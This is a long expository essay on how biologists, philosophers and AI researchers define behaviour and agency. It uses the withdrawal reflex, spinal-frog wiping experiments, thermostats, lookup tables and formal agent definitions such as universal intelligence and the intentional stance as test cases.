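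The researchers then proposed their own definition of behaviour as an internally coordinated response of a whole living organism, or a group of them, to internal or external stimuli. The response can be an inaction, as when a guard dog recognises its owner and doesn't bark. The definition excludes changes that are easier to understand as development, such as a rabbit growing thicker fur in winter. It also excludes information processing that leads to no response, so deciding to do nothing tomorrow is not behaviour under this definition, although 80% of survey respondents disagreed.

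Whether the withdrawal reflex counts as behaviour under this definition depends on whether the response belongs to the whole organism. Levitis and colleagues exclude responses that are most simply explained by processes in cells, tissues or a single organ, so they exclude sweating but include moving into the shade because of the heat. The withdrawal reflex involves skin, nerves, spinal cord and leg muscles, which favours counting it, but it can be explained without mentioning most of the body. The definition doesn't clearly settle the matter, and Levitis and colleagues marked a similar case as uncertain, that of a heart beating harder after a nightmare.

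Calhoun and El Hady (2023) asked about reflexes directly in a later survey, *Everyone knows what behavior is but they just don't agree on it*. They analysed 455 completed questionnaires from academics in fields ranging from neuroscience and ecology to engineering and philosophy. Respondents answered 48 questions with "yes", "maybe" or "no", and on 43 of those questions fewer than 80% gave the same answer.

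Some of this disagreement comes from the surveys' design. Calhoun and El Hady first tested their questions on colleagues to make sure that no question got a consistent answer. Levitis and colleagues also chose mostly borderline cases. We therefore can't infer from either survey how often researchers disagree about the behaviour they meet in their ordinary work. The surveys are better evidence of where researchers disagree.

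In the later survey, Calhoun and El Hady found that the underlying dimension that best separated respondents seemed to be whether reflexes are behaviour. They also used a clustering method to group respondents with similar patterns of answers, and found seven groups. Across all respondents, 67% of answers to the questions about reflexes were "yes". The figure was 94% in the group with the broadest concept of behaviour, 25% in a group that emphasised animals acting with intentions, and 19% in a group that emphasised cognition. The last two groups both rejected the knee-jerk reflex as behaviour, although the cognition group was often unsure about reflexes in general.

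Calhoun and El Hady also challenge the earlier finding that people contradict themselves. They trained a statistical model to predict a person's answers to half the questions from their answers to the other half. It was right 63% of the time on average, which was better than chance. They conclude that each person has a consistent definition, though definitions differ between people. But the inference is weak, because predictable answers show that beliefs follow regular patterns, and those patterns may still contain contradictions. For example, if everyone who says that behaviour requires muscles also says that sponges behave, the first answer predicts the second perfectly, but everyone in the group is inconsistent because sponges have no muscles.

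The psychologist B. F. Skinner had already seen why surveys might have this result. In a paper on the reflex that appears in *Cumulative Record*, he wrote that "lacking some arbitrary distinction," the term "behavior" would have to include everything that every part of an organism does. He thought the proper use of the term was much narrower but hard to define exactly.

### When behaviour is also action

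Most respondents to the 2023 survey agreed that behaviour does not have to be intentional. Philosophers of action, by contrast, commonly count an event as someone's action only if that person does it intentionally under at least one description.

The phrase "under at least one description" is there because people do many things at once. Suppose Maria flips a switch to warm the room, and the noise of the boiler wakes the cat, which she had forgotten about. She didn't wake the cat intentionally, but waking it was still her action, because it was the same act as turning on the heating, which she did intentionally. If she had tripped and fallen against the switch, she wouldn't have done it intentionally under any description, so neither turning on the heating nor waking the cat would have been her action.

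When Maria steps on a pin, her foot comes up before she can form any intention about it. She does not intentionally lift her foot, protect it or get off the pin, so the withdrawal does not count as an action under this condition. Being glad it happened would not make it intentional.

The case is more complicated if Maria steps on the pin deliberately to show a class how the reflex works. She then demonstrates the reflex intentionally, which she couldn't do unless her foot came up. It seems best to say that her action is stepping on the pin and that the withdrawal is an effect she intended, just as someone who holds a match under a smoke detector intends the alarm. Unlike the alarm, the withdrawal is a movement of her own body, so even with one's own body, intending a movement to happen is different from making it intentionally.

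Many people think this condition leaves too much out. A spider building a web seems to be doing something, unlike the beetle in the current, even if spiders have no intentions. A weaker condition would require only that the creature guide the movement. Roughly, this means that the creature controls the movement while it happens and would correct it if it started to go wrong. The spider meets this condition, but the beetle doesn't.

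A body also regulates many processes that its owner does not guide. Sweating increases as the body heats up and decreases as it cools, so something controls it, but we would not normally say that the person does. The guidance has to come from the creature as a whole, a requirement that was hard to apply in the biologists' definition. For a reflex, we therefore have to ask whether anything corrects the movement while it is happening and, if so, whether a correction by the spinal cord counts as a correction by the animal.

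| Standard | Rock that stays put | Thermostat | Withdrawal reflex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour: any detectable change | no | yes | yes |
| Behaviour: a set of allowed trajectories | yes | yes | yes |
| Behaviour: movement that an internal process produces | no | yes (the switch) | yes |
| Behaviour: Levitis and colleagues' definition | no | no, because it isn't alive | arguable |
| Action: intentional under some description | no | no | no |
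| Action: guided by the whole creature | no | no | depends on the two questions above |

### What a frog does without its brain

If someone puts an irritant on a frog's back, the frog wipes it off with a hind leg. A spinal frog, whose brain is no longer connected to its spinal cord, does this too, so the wipe is a reflex that the spinal cord can organise without the brain. Experimenters can measure how the wipe varies.

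A frog's wiping reflex varies a good deal with where the irritant is. Sergio and Ostry (1993), in *Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping*, summarise four forms that earlier researchers had identified. If the irritant is on the back, the frog brings its foot up and over. If it is on a hind leg, the frog bends the other hind leg and wipes with the inside of the ankle. If it is near the base of the spine, the frog bends a hind leg and wipes with the ankle, and if it is on the belly, the frog brushes its foot along the underside.

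In an experiment that Fukson and colleagues published in 1980, a frog could remove an irritant from its foreleg even when the foreleg was in a different position relative to the body. The irritant was on the same patch of skin each time but at a different point in space, so the same hind leg movement would not have reached it in both cases. The spinal cord must therefore combine information about where the stimulus is on the skin with information about where that part of the body is.

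Sergio and Ostry studied wipes of the back. They cut the spinal cords of seven bullfrogs at the level of the first vertebra and waited a day or two for the reflex to recover. They placed small pieces of acid-soaked blotting paper at eight positions on the back, in random order, with about ten trials per position. They tracked the joints 400 times a second using infrared markers on the back and leg. Four of the frogs provided most of the data.

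The movement had three phases. In the first, which lasted 250 to 500 milliseconds, the foot came over the back and stopped near the paper. In the second, which lasted 100 to 250 milliseconds, the tip of the foot moved away from the paper, apparently to build up force. In the third, which lasted 200 to 300 milliseconds, the leg straightened and knocked the paper off. The joints moved in much the same order each time. For example, the hip always bent twice and then extended.

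The further forward the paper was, the further forward the frog put the tip of its foot, and the relationship was nearly linear in each of the frogs for which Sergio and Ostry report it. The foot hardly touched the back before stopping, so contact with the skin cannot explain where it stopped.

However, the frogs made no such adjustment from side to side. They removed the paper whether it was near the midline or far from it, because a frog's foot is long enough that a different part of it could hit the paper. Someone who recorded only whether the paper came off would wrongly conclude that the reflex tracks the stimulus in both directions.

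The second phase is a similar warning. Earlier researchers had named it "aiming", but Sergio and Ostry found that the distance between the tip of the foot and the paper increased, on average, during this phase in every frog, so they renamed it "pre-whisk". The old name was partly apt, since the part of the foot that eventually hit the paper did get closer to it, but the frogs did not seem to be actively controlling that part.

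Even when the paper was in the same place, the tip of the foot stopped in somewhat different places on different trials. But for a given position of the tip, the joint angles varied little. Frogs also differed in how they used their joints. In some, the angle of the knee depended strongly on how far forward the paper was and the angle of a joint in the foot only weakly, while in others it was the other way round.

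These findings do not show whether anything corrects the movement once it has started. Testing that requires interfering with the signals that the spinal cord receives from the leg. *Afferent Roles in Hindlimb Wipe-Reflex Trajectories* (2000) reports such an experiment with 45 spinal frogs, in which one hind leg wiped the other. The experimenters cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the wiping leg to the cord. The leg still moved towards its target, but it set off in a different direction and the ankle followed a more curved path. The knee sometimes reversed, and the foot sometimes overshot and missed.

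So the reflex normally uses information about the wiping leg. The change in the initial direction suggests that the cord needs information about the leg's starting position before the movement begins. The reversals and overshooting are what we would expect if signals during the movement also help steer it, although a bad start alone could cause some of those errors. The leg still moved, so the cord can produce a rough version of the wipe without those signals.

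By the guidance condition, then, the frog's wipe is arguably more than something that happens to its leg. It is harder to say whether the wipe is something the frog does, because with the brain disconnected, the spinal cord guides the leg. Levitis and colleagues say that an organism can still count as a whole after an amputation if several organ systems take part in the response, which would support saying that the frog does it. A philosopher who thinks that an animal acts only when its brain is in control would disagree, and no measurement of the leg would settle the disagreement.

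### How fixed a reflex is

"A fixed response to a stimulus" can mean that the movement is always the same, or that the rule that produces it is always the same. The frog's wiping reflex is not fixed in the first sense, because where the foot stops depends on where the irritant is, and varies from one trial to the next even when the irritant doesn't move.

The second claim fares better. Along the length of the back, Sergio and Ostry's results fit a rule of roughly this form:

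position of the foot = a + b × position of the irritant + random variation,

where a and b are constants for a given frog and b is positive. From side to side, b is approximately zero. The rule gives a distribution of outputs for each current input, so it is a stochastic memoryless policy. To cover the foreleg experiment, the input must also include the position of the limb that carries the irritant, and to cover the experiment with the cut nerves it must include the position of the wiping leg.

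None of this requires the spinal cord to remember earlier stimuli, though a single wipe might require a little memory. The irritant is in the same place during all three phases of the wipe, but the leg does something different in each, so the irritant's position alone cannot determine what the leg does next. Either the cord also uses the leg's current position, in which case the rule can still be memoryless, or it tracks its progress through the sequence, which requires an internal state that lasts for up to about a second.

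How fixed a reflex appears also depends on how finely we describe it. If the only possible outputs are "wipes" and "doesn't wipe", a rule with two inputs may be good enough, just as "bend the leg if and only if the stimulus is painful" is good enough for many purposes. If the output is the position of the foot in millimetres, the rule needs several inputs and some randomness.

Some neuroscientists use "policy" for built-in rules that allow this kind of flexibility. In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) describe separate circuits in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, that each implement a "hard-wired" behavioural policy for one goal, such as feeding, drinking or mating. They contrast these with circuits elsewhere in the brain that learn a more general and flexible set of goals. An animal looking for food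 doesn't make the same movements every time, so "hard-wired" must describe the rule, not the movements.

The frog experiments tested each animal over a short period, so they show at most that the rule was stable for that long. The rule could still change over months as an animal grows, recovers from an injury or gets used to a stimulus, and evolution can change the inherited rule over many generations. Describing a reflex as "fixed" is therefore incomplete without saying what stays the same and for how long.

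## Agents defined by inputs and outputs, and agents defined by inner workings

The frog's wiping reflex and a chess player both have policies, but the chess player thinks ahead and the spinal cord that produces the reflex presumably doesn't. Some definitions of "agent" ignore this difference because they consider only what a system receives and what it does, so they mostly count a reflex as an agent. Others require a particular process inside the system, usually one that predicts what different actions would lead to, and these mostly exclude reflexes.

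### Anything that perceives and acts

In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. In a thermostat, the thermometer is the sensor and the switch is the actuator. In the withdrawal reflex, receptors in the skin are the sensors and leg muscles are the actuators. Russell and Norvig give blinking when something approaches the eye as an example of the condition-action rules that their simplest agents use.

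They distinguish an agent's function from its program. The *agent function* assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations, so it is a deterministic, history-dependent policy. It leaves out past actions because a deterministic agent's past actions follow from its past observations. The *agent program* is whatever produces those actions in a physical system. An experimenter could in principle discover the function, but not the program, by trying every sequence of observations and recording the responses.

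Russell and Norvig's main example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot detects which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and otherwise it moves to the other square. A table listing an action for every sequence of T observations would need 4^T entries, but the program has three lines because only the latest observation matters. Suppose the robot earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps. Russell and Norvig claim that no other agent has a higher expected score, although the program contains no goal, score or prediction. If the same robot also lost a point for each move, it would do badly, because it would keep moving between two clean squares.

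They sort agent programs into four basic kinds, and a designer can add learning to any of them. The heating systems in the table are invented examples.

| Kind of agent | What its program uses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple reflex | the current observation and condition-action rules | on below 20 degrees |
| Model-based reflex | also an internal record of things it cannot currently sense | remembers that someone opened a window |
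| Goal-based | also predictions of what each action would lead to, and a goal | works out when to switch on so that the room is warm by seven |
| Utility-based | also a score for each outcome | weighs a warm room against the cost of fuel |
| Learning | also feedback that changes any of these parts | discovers how quickly this room heats up |

The categories "simple reflex agent" and "utility-based agent" describe an agent's program, so knowing its function, the mapping from inputs to outputs, is not enough to tell them apart. A thermostat that calculated expected utilities at every reading, and always found that it should switch on below 20 degrees, would be a utility-based agent. An ordinary electromechanical thermostat with the same function is a simple reflex agent.

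Russell and Norvig offer their definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. We could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it perceives "2 + 2 =", but they think this would hardly help us understand it. We could also view a rock as an agent that perceives rain and chooses to stay still, but this would be even less helpful.

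### Every policy as an agent, with a score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, are more permissive still. They treat an agent as a policy, with no restrictions on what produces it, which could be an algorithm that outputs the digits of the square root of e or a person pressing buttons. One of their examples is a player who has to guess how many heads will come up when two coins land, and who always guesses one. The player's output is constant, like the rock's, and with fair coins it wins half the time, compared with a quarter for always guessing none or always guessing two.

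If everything with a policy is an agent, the word no longer separates anything from anything, and the interesting question is how capable each agent is. Legg and Hutter describe intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy is expected to collect in environment μ. The reward is part of what the environment sends to the agent, so each environment defines its own goal. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short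 program can print it, while a long random string almost always needs a long program. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next term. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward agents, on average, for making the simpler guess.

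A toy version with four environments shows how well a reflex performs. Half of the stimuli to the foot are painful, and each environment rewards a different pattern of bending the leg. The program lengths and the learner are invented. The learner finds out by trial and error what each environment rewards, and collects 90% of the available reward.

| What the environment rewards | Program length | Weight | Never bend | Withdrawal reflex | Toss a coin | Learner |
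| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the leg still | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bending every time | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bending only if the stimulus is painful | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bending only if it is not painful | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.675 |

The reflex does perfectly in the environment that suits it, but overall it does no better than flipping a coin or never moving the leg. For each of these environments, there is an equally simple one that rewards the opposite behavior, so a fixed rule's gains in one are cancelled by its losses in the other.

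The full set of environments is not so symmetrical, but Legg and Hutter rank their own examples in a similar way. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is good only at chess. A crude learner that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation scores higher. A learner that remembers two steps does better still, since it can exploit an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. One that also plans two steps ahead improves on that. In their example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no immediate reward and then get a larger one on the way down. Over two steps, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but a learner that considers only the next reward will climb only by accident. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers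 every environment in E, weighted by simplicity and by fit with its history, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The scores also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) disputes the weights themselves. It accepts that intelligence involves making good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

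The scores in the toy example are sensitive to the weights. If the program for the third environment were one bit shorter, the reflex would score 0.5 and the leg that never moves would score 0.4375. Switching to a different reference computer could easily change a program's length by one bit. Legg and Hutter point out that such differences have a fixed upper limit, which is small for reasonable computers, but even a small difference can reverse the ranking of two simple agents. The reflex is still an agent whatever the weights, because their definition counts anything with a score as an agent.

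### Keeping out ordinary programs

In the 1990s, "agent" became a fashionable word for software, and some computer scientists wanted a definition that would exclude programs such as payroll software. A payroll program reads in hours worked and prints payslips, so a definition that required only inputs and outputs would include it.

In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed that an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and so affects what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition because its payslips don't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then does nothing until someone starts it again. A thermostat meets it because the heating it turns on changes its next reading, and Franklin and Graesser accept it as a very simple agent. A rock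 is not an agent because it doesn't sense anything.

The withdrawal reflex affects what it senses later, because lifting the foot usually ends the painful stimulus. Whether the reflex has its own agenda is less clear, but if a thermostat has one, a reflex presumably does too.

Apart from the agenda, these conditions concern how a system relates to its surroundings, so an observer can check them without opening the system up. The same device can therefore be an agent in one place and not in another. If someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat no longer affects what it senses, so it stops being an agent until the boiler works again. Franklin and Graesser accept such consequences, saying that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

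Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995) instead listed four properties that an agent should have. It operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. They called this a weak notion of agency, in contrast to a stronger one that describes agents in terms of mental states such as beliefs and intentions. The thermostat fails even the weak version, because it doesn't communicate or take the initiative, and the withdrawal reflex fails for the same reasons. The communication requirement makes sense for programs that have to cooperate. As a general condition on agency it is odd, since it would exclude an animal that could do everything else on the list. (Definitions designed for organisms have different extra conditions, such as Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent be an individual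 distinct from its surroundings.)

### Learning a model, planning and acting

A much more demanding definition requires an agent to learn a model of its environment, use the model to plan how to reach a goal, and carry out the plan. The thermostat and the withdrawal reflex do none of these things.

On this definition, reinforcement learning researchers use the word "agent" carelessly, because they routinely apply it to whatever training produces. This is often a neural network whose settings no longer change. Together with a rule for choosing outputs, the network gives a probability for each output after each input, which makes it a policy. That doesn't settle whether it plans or represents a goal, and calling it an agent suggests that it does before anyone has checked. The field's habit of saying "agent" isn't evidence that it does, since the habit is older than these networks. "Policy"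 is accurate and assumes less, so it is the better word unless someone finds that the network searches several steps ahead for a way to reach a goal it represents, in which case "agent" would be right.

One reply is that this argument is right about the trained policy but goes too far, because the learning algorithm and the policy together are a better candidate for the agent. Together they arguably meet all three conditions. The algorithm learns about the environment, at least implicitly; the policy it produces serves as the plan; and running the policy carries out the plan. The case is stronger if the system keeps learning while in use. A trained policy alone meets the conditions only if it can still learn about an unfamiliar environment from what it observes there.

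The reply also works for a definition based only on inputs and outputs, on which an agent is a system that effectively pursues a goal in many unfamiliar environments. A good learning algorithm might do this, while a policy that did well where it was trained might be useless elsewhere. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the argument for saying "policy" was about trained policies, and the reply doesn't include the claim that trained policies are generally agents.

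It can also be unclear which policy someone is talking about. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, has a network that suggests moves and a search that examines where they lead. The network alone gives a policy that doesn't look ahead, while the network and search together give one that does. Someone who says that AlphaZero's policy plans ahead could therefore be right about the second policy but wrong about the first.

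*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, by Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, also requires an agent to plan with a model. The agent must be able to create a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. In their example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus weighs the exercise against the risk that rain will soak their books. The definition allows for the fact that real people rarely calculate expected utilities and sometimes choose badly.

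Adlam and colleagues do not claim this is the only correct definition. They set thermostats aside because they want to know whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do. To compare two actions, such a system would have to copy its information about the world and try out one action on each copy, but quantum mechanics does not allow perfect copying of an unknown state. A reflex calculates only one response, so it doesn't need a copy. The difference between reacting and deliberating is therefore a sharp physical one in quantum systems, though they concede that it is a matter of degree in ordinary brains and computers.

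They also cite experiments in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they could choose among several actions with different outcomes. This is weaker support, because a definition of agency is supposed to specify when people are in control, and the experiments measured when people feel that they are.

A definition based on inner workings also needs a test for whether a physical process is comparing options. For example, physicists can calculate a planet's path by comparing possible paths and finding the one that gives a quantity called the action its lowest (or at least a stationary) value. This doesn't show that the planet considers options, because the physicist does the comparing and nothing in the planet corresponds to the paths it doesn't take. The path also minimizes many other functions, and there is no reason to call any one of them the planet's preference.

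### Whether an agent must have learned

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, requires an agent to have control, but not intentions or reasons. Control means that the mechanism behind an action belongs to the agent, and he argues that a mechanism comes to belong to an agent through learning. On this view, newborn babies are not yet agents, but become agents by acting on the world and noticing the effects.

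His example is a simple learning program that plays a game against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first, the program moves left or right at random, whichever arrow it sees. Each success strengthens the connection between the arrow shown and the move made. In the simplest version of such a rule, every connection starts with a strength of 1, each success adds 1, and the program picks moves with probabilities proportional to the strengths of their connections to the arrow shown. For a given arrow, the chance of the right move starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one success and 10/11 after nine.

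The trained program, like a thermostat, has little more than a set of condition-action rules. Räz says they differ because the thermostat's designers chose its rule, while the program's designers handed control over to it. He adds that a system isn't an agent just because its behaviour depends on its history, so a thermostat that switches off for good after ten readings without a rise is not an agent either.

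Copies raise a difficulty. Suppose an engineer copies the connection strengths from the trained program into a new machine. The copy has the same policy and inner workings, but it has never learned anything itself. If it is not an agent, then agency depends on something that could not be discovered by examining the machine, inside or out. If it is an agent because the original learned, then it is hard to say why the withdrawal reflex does not also count as one because of what happened to earlier generations.

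Russell and Norvig treat learning as a matter of degree. An agent lacks autonomy, in their sense, to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations, but it is still an agent. Their example is a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. To them, the beetle is an agent with little autonomy. If all of this behaviour is innate, Räz would have to say that the beetle does not control it.

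### A table that copies a planner

Suppose we record in a table what a planning system would do after every possible history. A machine that chooses its actions by looking them up in the table has the same policy as the planner, but it doesn't plan.

The philosopher Ned Block (1981) argued against judging intelligence by behaviour, using the example of a machine that passes the Turing test just by looking up stored replies. In the test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Block's machine has a sensible reply stored for every conversation up to a certain length. He concluded that any intelligence in the replies belongs to the people who wrote them.

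Legg and Hutter answer that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large memory. If a table does well in a wide range of environments, it has a high score by definition. Under the definition that requires learning, planning and acting, the table is not an agent, however well it performs. The table and the planner always behave the same way, so no experiment on their behaviour could decide between these views.

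Nobody could build such a table for a complicated environment. With 10 possible observations at each step and 20 steps, it needs an entry for each sequence of one observation, each sequence of two, and so on:

10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries.

At a million entries a second, filling in the table would take about 3.5 million years. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for chess would have at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. The number of entries in a table for an hour of driving with one video camera would have more than 200 billion digits. They add that even if a table were small enough to store, its designer would still have to find out what to put in it.

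Given these numbers, we can be sure that no existing system that plays good chess uses a complete table. But Block's objection is about what intelligence is, and a machine can be a counterexample to a definition even if it would not fit in the universe. Complete tables are also possible in small environments. For example, a thermostat that reads whole degrees from 0 to 40 needs only 41 entries.

Adlam and colleagues argue that a table could not take the place of a model, partly because a table of past cases can only interpolate when something new comes up, while a system with a model can work out what would happen. This is a good objection to an incomplete table, but a complete one already contains every case. They also argue that any function that reliably picks the best action must already contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action. This doesn't follow, because a table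 can have "take the bus" stored next to "rain" without any information about what would happen to someone who walked, even though whoever filled in the table probably needed that information.

A planner is also easier to change than a table. If the walker buys a waterproof bag and stops worrying about wet books, one utility changes and the planner recalculates, whereas someone would have to rewrite much of the table. We could avoid this by including the walker's current utilities among the inputs, but then the table would need a separate entry for every combination of utilities and history.

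| What the definition requires | Rock | Thermostat | Withdrawal reflex | Complete table that copies a planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceiving and acting | only on a strained view | yes | yes | yes |
| A policy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Acting over time, with its own agenda, on what it will later sense | no | yes | probably | probably |
| Comparing the predicted consequences of actions | no | no | no | no |
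| Control that it acquired by learning | no | no | no | probably not |

### Building memory out of reflexes

A lookup table must be enormous to copy a planner. In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, the philosopher and psychologist Patrick Suppes (1969) found a more compact way to get complicated behaviour from simple responses. Critics of behaviourism had argued that conditioning, in which reinforcement attaches a stimulus to a response, could never explain abilities such as language. Suppes proved that for any finite automaton that can reach all its internal states from its starting state, some stimulus-response model comes to match it exactly as training goes on.

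The main trick is to count the system's last response as part of the next stimulus. The thermostat that switches on below 19 degrees and off above 21 then has six possible stimuli, since its last response was "on" or "off" and the reading is low, medium or high. A trainer can reinforce the right response to each, such as "on" for "on, medium" and "off" for "off, medium".

In a simple version of the learning theory, each reinforced trial has a fixed probability c of permanently attaching the right response to the stimulus. After n trials with a stimulus, the chance that the response is still unattached is (1 − c)^n. If c is 0.2, this chance is about 1% after 20 trials, and more training brings it as close to zero as we like.

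Critics objected that the trick works straightforwardly only when the visible response shows which state the machine is in. The thermostat that gives up after ten readings without a rise responds "on" every time, so its last response doesn't show whether this is the third failure or the ninth. Suppes's construction can still handle this case, but it needs a different "on" response for each stage of the count, and these responses look identical from outside. Because these hidden responses keep count, they are the kind of hidden internal states that behaviourists had hoped to do without.

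Another objection is that the trainer has to reinforce the correct response at every step, including the hidden ones, and so has to know how the finished automaton should work. A child learning to add long numbers, by contrast, may hear only that the final answer is wrong.

Neither objection shows a mistake in the theorem, which implies that calling something "only a chain of reflexes" is not a good reason to deny that it plans. A planner with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton, so in principle a chain of stimuli and responses could carry out the same steps. Someone who defines agents by their inner workings would have to ask whether the whole chain compares the consequences of actions, even though no single link does.

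### When success requires a model

If a system can succeed across enough different situations only by having a model of its environment, then we can infer something about its inner workings from its behaviour. Two recent theorems give conditions under which this holds, and Adlam and colleagues cite both to support their definition.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) consider a system that makes a single decision in an environment whose workings may change. The system has a policy for each change and must do nearly as well as possible under a very wide range of changes. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision does not affect the other variables that utility depends on, and that the best decision depends on how the environment works. They prove that in almost all such environments, one can use the system's choices to reconstruct the causal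 relationships and probabilities that matter for its utility. If the system is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

The room at 19 degrees shows the idea behind the proof. As before, a warm room with fuel burned has a utility of 10, a cold room with fuel burned 0, and a cold room with fuel saved 4. Switching on warms the room only if the door is shut, which normally has probability p. Suppose someone props the door open with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone. The door is then shut with probability (1 − q) × p, so switching on is best when 10 × (1 − q) × p is greater than 4. If the system stops switching on when q reaches 0.5, an observer who knows the utilities can calculate from its choices that p is 0.8, even though the system never reports p.

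An observer could learn nothing of this kind from an ordinary thermostat, which switches on at 19 degrees whatever q is, and so does badly when the door is nearly always open. The assumption that the best decision varies is necessary for a similar reason. If leaving the heating off were always best, the rock's policy would be optimal, and an observer could learn nothing about the door from it.

In *General Agents Need World Models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider systems that act over many steps in an environment with finitely many states. The system can observe every state and get from any state to any other, and the environment's probabilities stay the same over time. The system has at least two actions, and one of its inputs is a goal, which may be a long sequence of smaller goals. For every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction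 of the best possible. They prove that such a system's policy determines an approximate model of the environment's probabilities, which becomes more accurate as the system handles longer goals.

Their proof works by offering the system bets about its environment. Suppose turning on the heating in a cold room warms it by the next step with probability 0.8. With its first action, the system bets that in ten attempts the heating will warm a cold room either more than k times or at most k times. It then makes the ten attempts, and it meets its goal if it bet correctly. With k = 7, "more than 7" has a 68% chance, so a good system chooses that. With k = 8, "more than 8" has only a 38% chance, so it chooses "at most 8". If the system always chooses the likelier option, this switch shows that the probability of warming is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, the switch would come at k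 = 80 and narrow the range to between 0.794 and 0.804.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted systems, which only have to achieve goals that take a single step. In a cold room, such a system turns the heating on if that is more likely to warm the room immediately than leaving it off, whether the chance of success is 0.8 or 0.1. Its behaviour therefore shows which action is better but not by how much. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on one-step goals is not enough to recover the probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to the withdrawal reflex, because the reflex's only goal, if it has one, is to get the foot off the pin now.

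Both theorems are about policies, and a system has a model in this sense if someone could work out the model from what the system would do. A complete lookup table that took goals as inputs and did equally well would therefore also have a model of its environment, although it would never use that model to predict anything.

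## Agents as systems best explained by goals

A lookup table that copies a chess program's move in every position never plans, but the best way to predict its next move may still be to ask what a player who wants to win would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires if predicting it this way works well enough, regardless of how it works inside. Several researchers have since tried to turn his idea into a calculation. Their main problem is that almost any behavior can be described as pursuing some goal.

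### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores those details and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but this method fails when the clock can't work as designed, for example because it has been filled with liquid helium.

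The *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. As a first approximation, the predictor should assume that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, the predictor would expect a thermostat to turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room has reached the temperature it wants.

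For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". (His earlier paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) began with systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict this way at least sometimes.) He considers belief an objective matter, because the strategy either predicts well or doesn't, but he thinks we can discern beliefs only by adopting the strategy.

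He also finds that the strategy works in some surprising cases. A clam that believes there is danger keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. In places with late spring storms, gardeners should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. An electrician explained to him how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always "wants" the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

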